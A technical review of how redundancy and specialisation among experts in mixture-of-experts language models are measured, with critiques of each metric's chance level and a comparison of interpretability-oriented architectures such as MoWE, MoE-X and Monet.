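Relative to chance, the weights overlap more than the outputs do, so the factor of 1,000 is not evidence that weights and outputs are unrelated. The corrected ratios are also hard to compare directly, because their highest possible values are 1,048,576 for weights and 512 for outputs. Two experts' weights are clearly related but still far from similar, with a typical cosine of only 0.023, compared with 0.76 for outputs.

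The chance level for outputs also assumes that every direction is equally likely. If a layer's outputs vary mainly along a few directions, two unrelated outputs will overlap by much more than $1/512$. A better baseline would compare one expert's output on a token with another expert's output on a different, randomly chosen token. If that gave an overlap of 0.5, most of the 0.572 overlap would come from properties common to all outputs in the layer.

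Across the seven values of $\lambda$, Kim found a correlation of $r = -0.293$ between weight overlap and output overlap, with $p = 0.523$. Seven points are too few to tell us much, since the 95% confidence interval runs from $-0.857$ to 0.590 and so allows a strong negative or a fairly strong positive correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only about one time in five. For the five points in the table above, the correlation is $-0.15$, and leaving out $\lambda = 0.2$ changes it to $+0.90$.

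The experiment also raises the typical cosine between experts' weights only from 0.023 to 0.053, so it cannot show what happens to the outputs when the weights overlap strongly.

### Why orthogonal weights can give similar outputs

Two flattened matrices are at right angles when $\mathrm{tr}(W_1^{\top}W_2) = 0$, which is a single condition on the whole matrices. For one input $x$, the dot product of $W_1x$ and $W_2x$ is $x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,x$, and this can be far from zero even when the trace is zero. For example, take

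$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The flattened vectors are $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(1,0,0,-1)$, whose dot product is 0. But both matrices turn the input $(1,0)$ into $(1,0)$, and they turn $(0,1)$ into the opposite vectors $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The squared cosine between the two outputs is 1 for both inputs and averages 0.5 over all input directions.

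The inputs therefore matter as well as the weights. The average dot product over many inputs is $\mathrm{tr}(W_1^{\top}W_2C)$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$. If the two matrices are orthogonal to each other, this average is guaranteed to be zero only when the inputs are equally strong in every direction. If most inputs in the example lay close to the first axis, the two outputs would usually be almost the same.

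Flattened weights also depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Suppose expert 2 has the same neurons as expert 1 in a different order:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of the flattened matrices is again 0. If the columns of expert 2's output matrix are swapped to match, the two experts return the same output for every input. A low weight overlap therefore cannot show that experts differ unless their neurons are matched first. Kim's weight measure also covers only the up-projection, but an expert's output depends on all of its matrices.

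### Weight subspaces

Comparing subspaces avoids the problem of neuron order. A singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular input directions to which a matrix responds most strongly, and reordering the neurons does not change them. Let the columns of $Q_i$ be the $d$ strongest directions for expert $i$. The overlap between two experts is

$$s_{ij} = \frac1d\left\|Q_i^{\top}Q_j\right\|_F^2 ,$$

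which is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same subspace and 0 if they are at right angles. For random subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space the expected value is $d/D$. With $d = 1$ this is the $1/D$ for single vectors.

In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used this measure to check whether the experts in Zyphra's language model ZAYA1-8B were unusually redundant. They compared ZAYA1-8B with three other public models, using $d = 128$ and $D = 2048$, which gives a chance level of 0.0625. They also applied the measure to the directions in which experts write their outputs.

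| Model | Experts per layer | Input overlap | Ratio to chance | Output overlap | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-8B | 16 | 0.090 | 1.45 | 0.099 | 1.58 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 32 | 0.133 | 2.12 | 0.117 | 1.88 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 0.103 | 1.65 | 0.087 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 0.092 | 1.48 | 0.085 | 1.36 |

All the values are above chance but far below the maximum ratio of 16. Each pair of experts in ZAYA1-8B would have the measured input overlap if they shared about 4 of their 128 directions exactly and the others were random. For LFM2-8B-A1B, the number of shared directions would be about 10. Many weakly aligned directions could also give the same scores.

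The 128 directions account for only 18% to 31% of the squared weights on the input side and 23% to 39% on the output side, so experts could still overlap in the rest. Washbourne and colleagues present the measure only as evidence against obvious redundancy, not as a full test of specialisation.

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SD-MoE*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a related measure. They ranked each expert's directions by strength, split them into groups of 1%, and compared matching groups in two experts using the largest singular value of $Q_i^{\top}Q_j$, which is the cosine between the two best-aligned directions, one from each expert. For the strongest 1%, this was about 0.8 in a DeepSeek model and averaged about 0.7 across expert pairs, with some above 0.9. For the weaker groups, it was about 0.1.

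The chance level is higher for a best match than for an average. In a 2,048-dimensional space, the best-aligned directions of two random 20-dimensional subspaces have a cosine of nearly 0.2, so the weaker groups' value of 0.1 is no evidence of overlap. The strongest group's value of 0.8 is well above chance.

However, a single shared direction can make the largest singular value high. If two experts share one of their 20 strongest directions exactly and the other 19 are at right angles, the largest singular value is 1, but the average used for ZAYA1-8B is only 0.05. With 128 directions, a single pair with a cosine of 0.8 adds only $0.64/128 = 0.005$ to the average. The same model could therefore look highly redundant when measured by the largest singular value but close to random when measured by the average.

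Huang and colleagues attribute the common directions to gradient updates during training. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of terms $\delta x^{\top}$, where $x$ is the input and $\delta$ the error signal. If all inputs have a large component along the same few directions, every expert's weights receive large updates along those directions, regardless of which tokens the router sends to that expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, nearly every token activated the strongest directions. A direction that almost every token activates carries little information about which token is present, so sharing it does not imply that experts share more specific features.

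### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment compares what experts do on a common set of tokens. Let $Y_i$ contain expert $i$'s outputs, with one row per token, after subtracting the average output. In its usual linear form, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{ij} = \frac{\|Y_i^{\top}Y_j\|_F^2}{\|Y_i^{\top}Y_i\|_F\,\|Y_j^{\top}Y_j\|_F}.$$

A high value means that tokens which produce similar outputs in one expert also do so in the other. Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Expert*, describe their measure as linear centred kernel alignment, but the formula they give is different:

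$$K_{ij} = \frac{\langle Y_i^{\top}Y_i,\;Y_j^{\top}Y_j\rangle}{\|Y_i^{\top}Y_i\|_F\,\|Y_j^{\top}Y_j\|_F}.$$

The formula of Hua and colleagues compares the covariances of the experts' outputs, meaning how strongly they vary in each direction, without regard to which token produced which output. Suppose two experts each return a single number, and on four tokens expert 1 returns $1, 1, -1, -1$ while expert 2 returns $1, -1, 1, -1$. The usual formula gives 0 because these outputs are uncorrelated, but the formula of Hua and colleagues gives 1 because both sets of outputs have the same variance.

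The two formulas also have very different chance levels. If experts' outputs are independent and random, with $H$ entries for each of $T$ tokens, the expected similarity is about $H/(T+H)$ under the usual formula and $T/(T+H)$ under the published one. With ten times as many tokens as output entries, these are 0.09 and 0.91. If the code follows the published formula, a high value may reflect little more than the experts' outputs being spread over the same directions.

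Hua and colleagues combine all the pairwise similarities into one redundancy score. They compute the eigenvalues of the matrix $K$ and then the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i,j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|}{2E\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

Four completely dissimilar experts give four eigenvalues of 1 and $\rho = 0$. Two pairs of identical experts give eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0 and $\rho = 0.5$, and four identical experts give $\rho = 0.75$. With many experts that all have the same pairwise similarity, $\rho$ is close to that similarity, so independent random outputs could give a $\rho$ of about 0.91 in the example above.

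They used the score to compare standard models with models in which several layers share a pool of experts. Models with a larger shared pool had lower redundancy and lower loss, and the best design matched a standard model's loss with 70% to 80% as many experts. But lower redundancy did not always come with lower loss. Running more of the experts that belong to a single layer reduced redundancy but raised the loss, while dividing the shared pool into two groups increased redundancy but slightly lowered the loss.

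### Outputs on the same token

Pairwise expert similarity compares the experts' outputs token by token. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, define it as the average cosine over all pairs of experts and all tokens in a sample:

$$\mathrm{PES} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(f_i(x),\,f_j(x)\big)\right],$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The chance level is 0, and a high value means that the experts would change the hidden state in the same direction. In a model with 3.1 billion parameters and 32 experts per layer, the lowest value in any layer was 0.0241 with the usual load-balancing loss. It was 0.0028 with a different loss that acts on the router. In a smaller model the values were 0.0255 and 0.0044.

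These values are much smaller than the output overlap of 0.572 that Kim found, but the two measures differ. Omi and colleagues keep the sign of each cosine. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.75 and half had $-0.75$, the average would be 0, while the average square would be 0.56. They also report the layer with the lowest similarity, whereas Kim averages over layers.

It also matters which experts are compared. Omi and colleagues run every expert on every token, including experts that the router would not select and whose outputs the model would not use. Kim compares only the two selected experts, which may be more similar because both suit the token. The selected experts are the relevant ones for measuring redundancy in use.

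Another way to check for overlap is to run fewer experts and see how much performance falls. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) reports this test for a 20-billion-parameter model trained with six experts per token. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.3% to 35.5% when only one expert ran. If the six outputs were nearly the same, dropping five would have made little difference. But some of the fall may come from a change of scale, because the average of six different output vectors is shorter than a typical single one.

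### Router vectors

Another measure compares the vectors that the router uses to score the experts. If these vectors are the columns of $R$, the off-diagonal entries of $R^{\top}R$ are their dot products. The loss that Omi and colleagues add to the router is

$$\left\|R^{\top}R - I\right\|_1 ,$$

the sum of the absolute differences from the identity matrix. It is 0 when all the router vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Random vectors have an expected squared cosine of $1/D$, or 0.00065 for the 1,536-dimensional hidden state in their larger model.

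A high overlap means that two experts receive similar scores, so the router tends to select them together, but they may still compute different things. Output similarity was lower under this loss, which suggests that the router influences what experts learn. However, the comparison also removed the usual load-balancing loss, so either change could have lowered the similarity.

Huang and colleagues found that router vectors in Qwen1.5-MoE align with the strongest directions of the experts' weights, and they conclude that common information dominates routing. But a component that all router vectors share does not affect routing. Suppose two experts have the router vectors $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$. Their cosine is 0.99, but the router's choice between them depends only on whether the second entry of the hidden state is larger than the third, because the first entry adds the same amount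 to both scores. Subtracting the average router vector before measuring alignment would remove the shared component.

### Routing counts

Routing counts show which experts a model uses for different kinds of text. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, ran several large models on text from domains such as medicine, law and code. For each domain and layer, they compute the share $P_e$ of selections that goes to each expert and compare it with even use:

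$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{e=1}^{E} P_e \ln\frac{P_e}{1/E}.$$

They average this over layers and call the result routing specialisation. It is 0 if all experts are used evenly and $\ln E$ if one expert receives everything. In medicine, the value was 1.09 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and 0.31 for DeepSeek-R1. Assuming natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to using about 43 of 128 experts evenly in the Qwen model and 188 of 256 in the DeepSeek model.

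Their second measure, domain isolation, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one domain's routing shares and those of the other domains. It is close to 0 when routing doesn't depend on the domain. For medicine, it was 0.58 for the Qwen model and 0.31 for DeepSeek-R1.

High isolation means that different domains use different experts, but those experts may still store the same features. For example, medical and legal text both contain commas and negations. If no expert handles both kinds of text, each group of experts needs its own copy of these features. A model with high isolation could therefore have more duplicated features rather than fewer.

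Wang and colleagues also compute an effective rank from a table of routing shares with one row per layer and one column per expert number. They suggest that the low values for Qwen3-235B indicate a lot of redundancy. But expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next, and renumbering the experts in a layer can change the rank. For example, two layers with shares $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ have a rank of 1, but swapping the experts in the second layer gives a rank of 2.

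The measure also divides by the number of layers. In mathematics, the score was 0.28 for Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, and 0.44 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which has 48. Before this division, the effective ranks were about 26 and 21, so the larger model had the higher value.

### Do the measures agree on which models are redundant?

The published studies have too few models in common to answer this question. Qwen3-30B is the only model that appears in both the subspace comparison by Washbourne and colleagues and the routing study by Wang and colleagues. Its relatively low subspace overlap is consistent with its relatively high domain isolation, but one model is not enough to establish that the two measures agree. Huang and colleagues studied other Qwen and DeepSeek models, and Hua and colleagues measured redundancy only in models they trained themselves.

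Even a single method can rank models differently depending on which weights it compares. Washbourne and colleagues found that LFM2-8B-A1B has the highest overlap on both the input and output sides, while ZAYA1-8B has the lowest on the input side but the second highest on the output side. A useful test would apply all the measures to the same models, with a chance level for each measure, and compare the rankings.

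### Counting duplicated features directly

Researchers can count duplicate features in multi-expert sparse autoencoders because each learned feature has its own vector. These autoencoders divide their features among experts and run only a few experts on each input. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders, with 24,576 features in total, on the hidden states of GPT-2, a small dense language model.

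They count a feature as redundant if its cosine with any other feature exceeds 0.9. Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because a random vector in GPT-2's 768-dimensional hidden space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with the closest of 24,575 other random vectors.

When one expert ran per input, many features had near-copies in other experts. When two or more ran, similar features occurred mainly within the same expert. The paper claims 99% less redundancy than earlier multi-expert autoencoders.

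As in the toy models, running one expert per input favours copying common features into several experts. With two experts per input, one can supply the common feature while the other supplies something more specific. The router must still select the expert with the common feature whenever that feature is needed.

Xu and colleagues also amplify the difference between each encoder vector and the average vector of its expert. With 16 active features per input, this more than halved the proportion of redundant features. Part of the reduction may be automatic, because amplifying the differences lowers the cosine between vectors that share a large average component. A pair's cosine could drop from 0.91 to 0.89, so that the pair no longer counted as redundant, although the features had hardly changed.

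The proportion of redundant features also does not give the number of distinct ones. An autoencoder with 100 features has 100% redundancy whether they form 50 pairs of identical copies or 10 groups of 10, but it has 50 distinct features in the first case and 10 in the second. Grouping the copies and counting the groups would distinguish the two cases.

These experts belong to the autoencoder, not the language model. The experiment shows that routing can cause duplication, but not how many duplicates the experts in a model such as OLMoE contain.

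### Similar experts and shared features

Experts can have similar outputs without sharing any features that depend on the input. Suppose expert 1 returns $(10, x_1, 0)$ and expert 2 returns $(10, 0, x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the values of different features. When both values are 1, the cosine is 0.99, but almost all of this similarity comes from the constant 10, which carries no information about the token. The overlap of 0.572 that Kim measured is also compatible with the experts computing different features. If two outputs of equal length consist of a common part and unrelated individual parts, a cosine of 0.76 means that the individual parts make up about a quarter of each output's squared length.

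Two experts can also detect the same feature without having similar weights or outputs. Reordering the neurons in a copy of an expert can make its weights look unrelated to the original's without changing its outputs. Two experts might also detect French text but write the result in directions at right angles to each other, say $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

A more direct test would start with a candidate feature that has direction $v$ in the hidden state. Adding a small amount $\alpha$ of this direction to the input of expert $e$ changes the expert's output by

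$$\Delta_e = f_e(x + \alpha v) - f_e(x).$$

The length of $\Delta_e$, averaged over tokens that the router sends to expert $e$, measures how strongly the expert responds to the feature. Random directions of the same length provide a chance level. The angles between the $\Delta_e$ of different experts show whether they use the feature in the same way. Repeating this for many features would give a table with one row per feature and one column per expert, to which the sharing statistics for toy models could be applied.

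## Architectures designed to keep features apart

Trained models usually differ in size, data and architecture, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in their scores. Some researchers have redesigned part of the expert layer and compared the result with ordinary models trained on the same data. They have given each expert its own outputs, reduced the number of active neurons, or greatly increased the number of experts. Their results help show which parts of a layer affect each measure.

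### Separate outputs for each expert

In a standard mixture, every selected expert returns a vector as wide as the model's hidden state, and the layer adds these vectors together. Experts that handle different features can therefore write to the same entries of the output vector.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* introduces a layer, called MoWE, that divides the output coordinates among the experts. Each selected expert $e$ still reads the whole input $x$, but it computes values only for its own slice $S_e$ of the output $y$:

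$$y_{S_e} = \begin{cases} \alpha_e(x)\,u_e(x) & \text{if the router selects expert } e,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha_e$ is the gating weight and $u_e$ is the expert's output.

Suppose a layer has four coordinates and the router selects two experts with gating weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In a MoWE layer, the first expert might be assigned coordinate 1 and return 0.8, while the second might be assigned coordinate 3 and return $-0.5$. The output is then $(0.48, 0, -0.2, 0)$, and each nonzero value comes from one expert. Standard experts might return $(0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.4)$ and $(-0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0)$. Their weighted sum is $(0.28, 0.36, 0.08, 0.24)$, and its first two values combine both experts' outputs.

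The restriction has to apply to the final output because standard experts already keep their neurons in separate slots, which their output matrices then map to the same coordinates. If a MoWE layer gave its experts private neurons but applied one unrestricted matrix to all of them, it could compute the same function as a standard mixture.

The outputs of two MoWE experts always have a dot product of 0, but the experts can still store the same features. This is also true of standard experts whose outputs are at right angles. One MoWE expert could also use positive values for one feature and negative values for another, like the opposite pairs in the toy models.

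Experts can have zero overlap without specialising. In a small reconstruction task with 16 groups of features, a MoWE model trained without a load-balancing loss sent almost every input to the same two experts. The choice of experts carried only 0.009 nats of information about the active group, out of a possible 2.77. A small load-balancing loss raised this to 1.56 nats. With or without the loss, the model reconstructed about 97% of inputs exactly, and the overlap between experts was 0.

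### Locating 32 known causes

The main controlled experiment tests whether information about a known cause ends up in a few coordinates. Each example has one of 32 hidden causes. A cause turns on 18 of the 256 input bits with probability 0.85 each, and 8 of the 128 target bits with probability 0.95 each. Every other bit turns on with probability 0.02. The model receives only the input bits, so it has to infer the cause to predict the target.

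The study trained two runs each of a dense model (82,800 parameters), a standard mixture (345,500) and a MoWE model (202,600), all with a 128-dimensional hidden state. Both mixtures select four of 32 experts, and each MoWE expert has four coordinates of its own.

All three models predicted 97.8% of the target bits correctly and got the whole target right about 6% of the time. This is as good as the task allows, because even a model given the correct cause every time would get all 128 bits right only $0.95^8 \times 0.98^{120} = 5.9\%$ of the time. Differences in how the models represent the causes therefore do not come from differences in performance. The routers of the two mixtures also carried about the same amount of information about the causes, about 3.0 nats out of a possible 3.47.

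To measure how many causes share a coordinate $j$, the study computes the absolute correlation $a_{j,c}$ between the coordinate and each cause $c$. It then turns these values into shares:

$$p_{j,c} = \frac{a_{j,c}}{\sum_{c'} a_{j,c'}}, \qquad \text{purity} = \max_c p_{j,c}.$$

The effective number of causes is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of these shares, as in the entropy-based count of features. If one cause has a share of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the purity is 0.7 and the effective number is 2.6. The study also applies these formulas to whole slices and to the increase in each cause's prediction loss when a slice is set to 0.

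MoWE had higher purity and fewer effective causes than the dense model and the standard mixture, for both coordinates and slices. Setting one slice to 0 also harmed predictions for fewer causes in MoWE than in the standard mixture.

However, the scores based on correlations cannot reach their ideal value of 1. If the causes are equally common, a coordinate's correlation with a cause is proportional to the difference between the coordinate's average value for that cause and its overall average. These differences add up to 0, so none can exceed half the total of their absolute values, and purity is at most 0.5.

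| Coordinate | Purity | Effective causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for one cause, 0 for all others | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| 1 for one cause, $-1$ for another, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | 2 |

The effective number thus makes a coordinate that mixes two causes look cleaner than one that perfectly detects a single cause. The test that sets slices to 0 does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence for MoWE.

In the standard mixture, the study found an average overlap of 0.0096 between the outputs of different experts. With four of 32 experts selected, the normalisation allows a maximum of $3/32 = 0.094$, so their outputs already pointed in largely different directions, although positive and negative overlaps can cancel in this measure. A low overlap does not make individual coordinates pure, because directions at right angles need not line up with the coordinates. MoWE's advantage may therefore come mainly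 from aligning features with the coordinates, which reduces polysemanticity but not necessarily superposition.

### Readable coordinates in language models

*Mixture of Wide Experts* then compares 19-layer language models trained on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. Both mixtures have 768 experts per layer with eight neurons each, and their routers select 38 experts per token. The hidden state also has 768 coordinates, so each MoWE expert is assigned just one.

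| Model | Total parameters | Multiplications per token | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 |
| Standard mixture | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.22 |

The losses, averaged over two runs, correspond to perplexities of about 11.6 for the dense model, 11.2 for MoWE and 9.2 for the standard mixture. Restricting the outputs therefore raises perplexity much more than MoWE lowers it relative to the dense model, though part of the gap between the mixtures may come from the standard mixture's extra parameters.

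MoWE's advantage over the dense model also depends on comparing them at equal computation per token. In a 10-layer pilot, a dense model with as many total parameters as MoWE used twice as much computation per token and reached a lower training loss after half as many tokens (2.83, compared with 2.96 for MoWE).

To measure how readable a coordinate is, a language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) describes it from 20 passages in which its value is especially high. The same model then rates how well the description fits 20 further passages, giving a score $r$ between 0 and 1. Because a vague description may fit almost anything, the study also rates a description borrowed from another coordinate, which gives a score $q$. Coordinate specificity is

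$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}.$$

The score is 0 if the coordinate's own description fits no better than the borrowed one, and 1 if the coordinate's own description fits perfectly. As a control, the study repeats the test after rotating the output space at random.

| Model | Own description, $r$ | Borrowed description, $q$ | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
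| MoWE | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |
| Standard mixture | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

Each row covers 1,900 coordinates, 100 from each layer, but only one checkpoint per architecture. The 95% confidence interval for MoWE's lead over the standard mixture runs from 0.185 to 0.333. The interval reflects variation between layers and coordinates but not between training runs.

The standard mixture has the highest score for its own descriptions, but its specificity is low because the descriptions also fit other coordinates. About 56% of the passages that most strongly activate its coordinates are code, compared with 39% for MoWE, so a description such as "source code" fits many coordinates.

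MoWE's low score for borrowed descriptions may partly result from its sparse outputs. One unusual token can strongly activate every coordinate in the other two models, but not in MoWE, where at most 38 of the 768 coordinates are nonzero at any token. A dense model trained to keep only its 38 largest output values would show how much of the improvement comes from sparse outputs alone.

An earlier test on smaller models also found lower specificity in the standard mixture than in the dense model (0.193 against 0.388), but for a different reason. The mixture's own descriptions fitted worse (0.262 against 0.427), while borrowed descriptions fitted poorly in both models.

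The study also trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the dense and MoWE models. The learned features had specificities of 0.489 for the dense model and 0.556 for MoWE, so the dense model's outputs contain readable features that aren't visible in its individual coordinates. The study reports no such autoencoder for the standard mixture, so we can't tell from the mixture's low specificity whether its outputs lack readable features or have them in directions other than the coordinates.

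To test whether MoWE's readable coordinates affect its predictions, the researchers zeroed four whose labels relate to numbers and measurement. This lowered the probability of "degrees" after "A right angle is 90" from 0.715 to 0.670. The effect on the model's score for this word was about 12 times the 95th percentile for zeroing random sets of four active coordinates. The four coordinates clearly affect this prediction, but the model can still make it without them.

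### Clean neurons and mixed outputs

Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons inside experts detect concepts better than neurons in dense layers do. This does not necessarily contradict the standard mixture's low coordinate specificity, which is measured on the layer's output after the selected experts' contributions are added together. Herbst and colleagues measured neuron activations, before the expert's output matrix is applied.

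Suppose a neuron in expert 1 responds only to French text and writes $(1, 1)$ to a two-dimensional output, while a neuron in expert 2 responds only to code and writes $(1, -1)$. Each neuron responds to one feature, but both output coordinates respond to both features. Adding a third neuron with its own feature and direction would also create superposition.

The models in the MoWE study differ greatly in how many neurons write to the same outputs. Each layer of the dense model has 455 neurons for 768 coordinates, so their output directions could all be at right angles to each other. The standard mixture has $768 \times 8 = 6{,}144$ neurons, so many of their output directions must overlap, although only 304 neurons run on each token. This overlap could make the mixture's coordinates less readable than the dense model's, even if its neurons were cleaner. Selected experts may also produce similar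 outputs, which would spread common information over many coordinates.

The rotation control suggests that the architectures also differ in whether training favors individual output coordinates. Inside an expert, Swish encourages features to align with individual neurons. No such function acts on the output coordinates of a dense layer or a standard mixture, and rotating these coordinates hardly changes their specificity. In MoWE, the router turns each coordinate on or off separately, which encourages features to align with individual coordinates.

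### MoE-X: fewer active neurons

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) treats a mixture of experts as one very wide layer that contains every expert's neurons, each multiplied by its expert's gating weight, so the neurons of unselected experts are 0. The paper's architecture, MoE-X, makes this layer sparser by using ReLU neurons, which are often exactly 0, and by sending each token to the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons.

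Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from the experts' weights. If the inputs to an expert's $D$ neurons follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected number of active neurons is

$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $D = 2048$, a ratio $\mu/\sigma$ of $-1$ gives about 325 active neurons and a ratio of $-1.5$ gives about 137, so the router prefers the second expert. In the trained models, this routing reduced the number of active neurons from about 313 to 166. An expert might also have few active neurons because it has little to contribute to a token, but the training loss discourages the model from relying on such experts.

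Yang and colleagues tested the neurons in models trained to predict chess games written as text, because the true board position is always known. A board has 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3" (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece). Coverage is the best F1 score any single neuron achieves for each property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well neurons with at least 95% precision together recover the whole board.

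| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

These models have the same number of active parameters and almost equal losses. Most of MoE-X's gain over the standard mixture comes from the ReLU. Reconstruction was 0.829 with the ReLU alone and 0.740 with the new router alone. In the dense model, the ReLU lowered reconstruction to 0.581.

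Coverage favours models with more neurons because it uses only the best neuron for each property. The mixtures in the main comparison have 16,384 neurons in the tested layer, four times as many as the dense model. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any of those mixtures. The training schedules may have differed, but the result suggests that width can raise coverage without routing.

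The starting weights also matter. Yang and colleagues initialised MoE-X from a trained dense model, a method called upcycling. When trained from scratch, MoE-X had a reconstruction score of 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model trained for longer. Upcycling normally starts every expert as a copy of the same dense layer, so the experts initially share all their features. Neither chess score measures how many copies remain after training, because extra copies of a good neuron do not lower either score.

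In language models, MoE-X performed about as well as a standard mixture-of-experts model. Its perplexity on OpenWebText was slightly higher at the small size (19.42 against 18.36) and slightly lower at the medium size (14.78 against 15.43). A language model judged the small MoE-X's neurons to be about as interpretable as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the medium MoE-X's neurons to be more interpretable. But the small MoE-X used 180 million active parameters and the medium one 555 million, compared with 124 million for the small GPT-2.

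### Monet: many small experts

An expert with a narrow task may be easier to interpret, and experts can have narrower tasks if a model has more of them. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that in image classification, removing an expert affected accuracy on fewer classes as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, use 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so their architecture, Monet, assembles them from parts. In the horizontal version, 512 input halves and 512 output halves give $512^2 = 262{,}144$ combinations. Expert $(i, j)$ computes

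$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j ,$$

where $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the input half, $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to the output half, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The router selects the two halves separately. If it selects input halves 1 and 2 and output halves 1 and 3, all four combinations contribute.

Shared features are difficult to count in this design because all 512 experts with the same input half have identical neurons and differ only in their outputs. If one input half contains a neuron for French, 512 experts store that feature by construction. The vertical version instead splits each expert into left and right halves, so two experts can share half of their neurons.

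Park and colleagues tested specialisation by removing experts. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router's probability for it was at least twice as high in that subject as in any other. They then removed the experts for one subject at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU. Averaged over the 14 subjects in their chart, accuracy fell by about 2.7 percentage points in the targeted subject and 0.2 points in the others. Accuracy had little room to fall, because Monet models of about this size answered only 34% to 36% of the questions correctly, and guessing gives 25%.

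The effect was clearer for programming languages. Removing a code model's experts for one language lowered the share of that language's problems it could solve within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 percentage points. The average drop for the other languages was at most 1.8 points.

Removing experts from OLMoE-1B-7B reduced performance on other subjects more than removing Monet's experts did, but the comparison is uneven. None of OLMoE's experts met the criterion for specialisation, so Park and colleagues removed the most active expert for each subject. They also removed about 6% of the dense comparison model's neurons per subject, but only 2.2% of Monet's experts. Removing equal shares of randomly chosen units from each model would show how much damage comes from the amount removed.

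Monet performs slightly worse than dense models of similar size. On an average of eight benchmarks, its vertical version scored 0.6 to 1.0 points lower and its horizontal version 1.7 to 2.1 points lower. It does not save computation the way a standard mixture does, because its implementation runs all the expert halves and sets the weights of unselected ones to 0.

### Which results can be compared

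The chess experiments compare MoE-X directly with Monet. With equal active parameters, the horizontal Monet had a coverage of 0.312 and a reconstruction score of 0.528, and the vertical one had 0.283 and 0.482. Both coverage scores were below the dense model's 0.356. Yang and colleagues suggest that selecting the two halves of each expert separately prevents experts from working independently. Upcycling may also have favoured MoE-X, since they mention it only for that model.

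These low scores are compatible with the results of removing Monet's experts. Chess coverage measures whether one neuron detects one property, whereas the removal test measures whether a whole group of experts matters more for one subject than for others. Such a group can be specialised even if every neuron in it responds to several features.

Herbst and colleagues' one-neuron scores resemble coverage because both take the best F1 score for each concept. But coverage includes inputs on which the neuron's expert does not run, so the two scores cannot be compared directly.

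None of the other studies reports a figure comparable to MoWE's specificity of 0.523. MoE-X's language test also uses a language model as judge, but it examines neurons instead of output coordinates and measures accuracy on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the architectures by how much they reduce performance is just as hard, because the studies report loss, perplexity or benchmark accuracy for models trained on different data.

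The MoWE researchers have released checkpoints of all three 19-layer models. Probing the models' neurons would show whether the standard mixture combines cleaner neurons with less readable outputs.
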